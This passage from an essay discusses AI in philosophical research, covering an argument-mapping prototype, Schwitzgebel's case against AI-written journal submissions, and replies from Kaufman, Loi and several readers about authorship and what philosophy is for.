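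In this structure, a rebutting defeater would be an objection to a premise, while an undercutting defeater would be an objection to the support for it. If either succeeded, a user could find every conclusion that relied on the premise. Pensatura also uses Lean, a proof-checking program, to check arguments written in formal language. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether a premise about Smith's knowledge is true. The system also has tools for assigning probabilities, but they will need figures that nobody has for how reliable verdicts are.

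The prototype already processes about 2 billion tokens (words and parts of words) a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. He is also asking philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success. Dai thought this question was the hardest, and more computation won't settle it.

### Human authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, whose experiments found that the order of trolley cases influences even specialists in ethics, argues that journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports his reason. Readers with limited time and expertise need evidence about how good an article's evidence is, and the fact that an expert wrote the article provides some. He thinks this would hold even if a model had produced exactly the same text.

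The point follows from ordinary reasoning about testimony. If a careful birdwatcher and a random sentence generator both produce the sentence "There's an eagle," only the birdwatcher's gives us a reason to look up. Schwitzgebel thinks experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. An expert who reads a model's draft and agrees with it has not used that sensitivity in the same way, because it is easy to accept an approximate word once it is on the page. Schwitzgebel does not oppose every use of AI in philosophical writing.

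The argument matters most for philosophical data, because readers can check a deduction whoever wrote it but have to rely on the author's judgment when told that something is clear. When a philosopher writes that Smith clearly doesn't know, readers assume she has considered the case and found it clear. A model that writes the same sentence may be repeating the literature.

Several readers of Daily Nous raised objections. Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would not be worth reading. It would be, because mathematicians could check it step by step. Braham also gave the example of an AI's convincing answer to the problem of consciousness, but that answer would probably depend on premises that readers could only judge for themselves.

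Dale Miller objected that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity hardly matters. A pseudonymous logician replied that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, but pointed out that journals have no public way to verify who wrote them, so a ban would rest on authors' promises and editors' suspicions.

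Schwitzgebel's case also depends on his claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. If models became better judges than most philosophers, the same reasoning would make AI authorship a reason to read an article. His argument therefore applies to present models, not to machines in general. For now, authorship makes a difference to one reader, who had always assumed that difficult passages by human authors would eventually make sense and so were worth the effort, but had no such confidence in those by Claude.

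### What philosophy is for

All these proposals assume that philosophers want correct answers. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), Daniel Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy aims at a "pile of truths". Philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia, he says, and supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He thinks philosophy is more like literature than science because it expresses a particular person's outlook and history, so it matters where ideas come from. He also thinks philosophers need to talk to one another, and those who prefer to work alone with a chatbot have lost sight of this.

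His history is selective. One reader replied that philosophers once argued about whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, but scientists made so much progress on these questions that people stopped calling them philosophical. That leaves philosophy with whatever is still unsettled. The settled questions could also give Shulman's plan a better test than forecasting does. Developers could train a system only on text from before a question was settled and see whether its way of weighing the arguments led to the right answer. The test would still favour systems that are good at anticipating evidence, and for some questions about knowledge or rightness there may never be any more evidence.

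Another reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, accepted that philosophers don't accumulate truths but argued that they do accumulate results about which objections each theory faces and which versions of it fail. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at finding such results, since much of the work consists of trying one combination of claim and objection after another. This seems right about much recent philosophy. The work also requires less judgment, because a model can report that the justified-true-belief theory conflicts with the usual verdict on Smith without deciding which to give up.

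Kaufman's view has more force in ethics. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that people disagree both about what ethical inquiry is and about what it demands of those who do it. If so, we can't assess AI-assisted work in ethics by its output alone, the way we could assess a cancer drug. Loi concludes that philosophers should disclose how they used AI, a milder remedy than Schwitzgebel's ban.

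Another reader of Kaufman's post observed that even if philosophy does aim at truths, it may be valuable for philosophers to understand something by working it out themselves or with others. Suppose someone used a model that weighed all the data about promises correctly to learn exactly when she may break one. She would have good reason to follow its advice. But if a friend asked her why a broken promise was wrong, she could only repeat the model's answer, unless she had gone through the cases herself.
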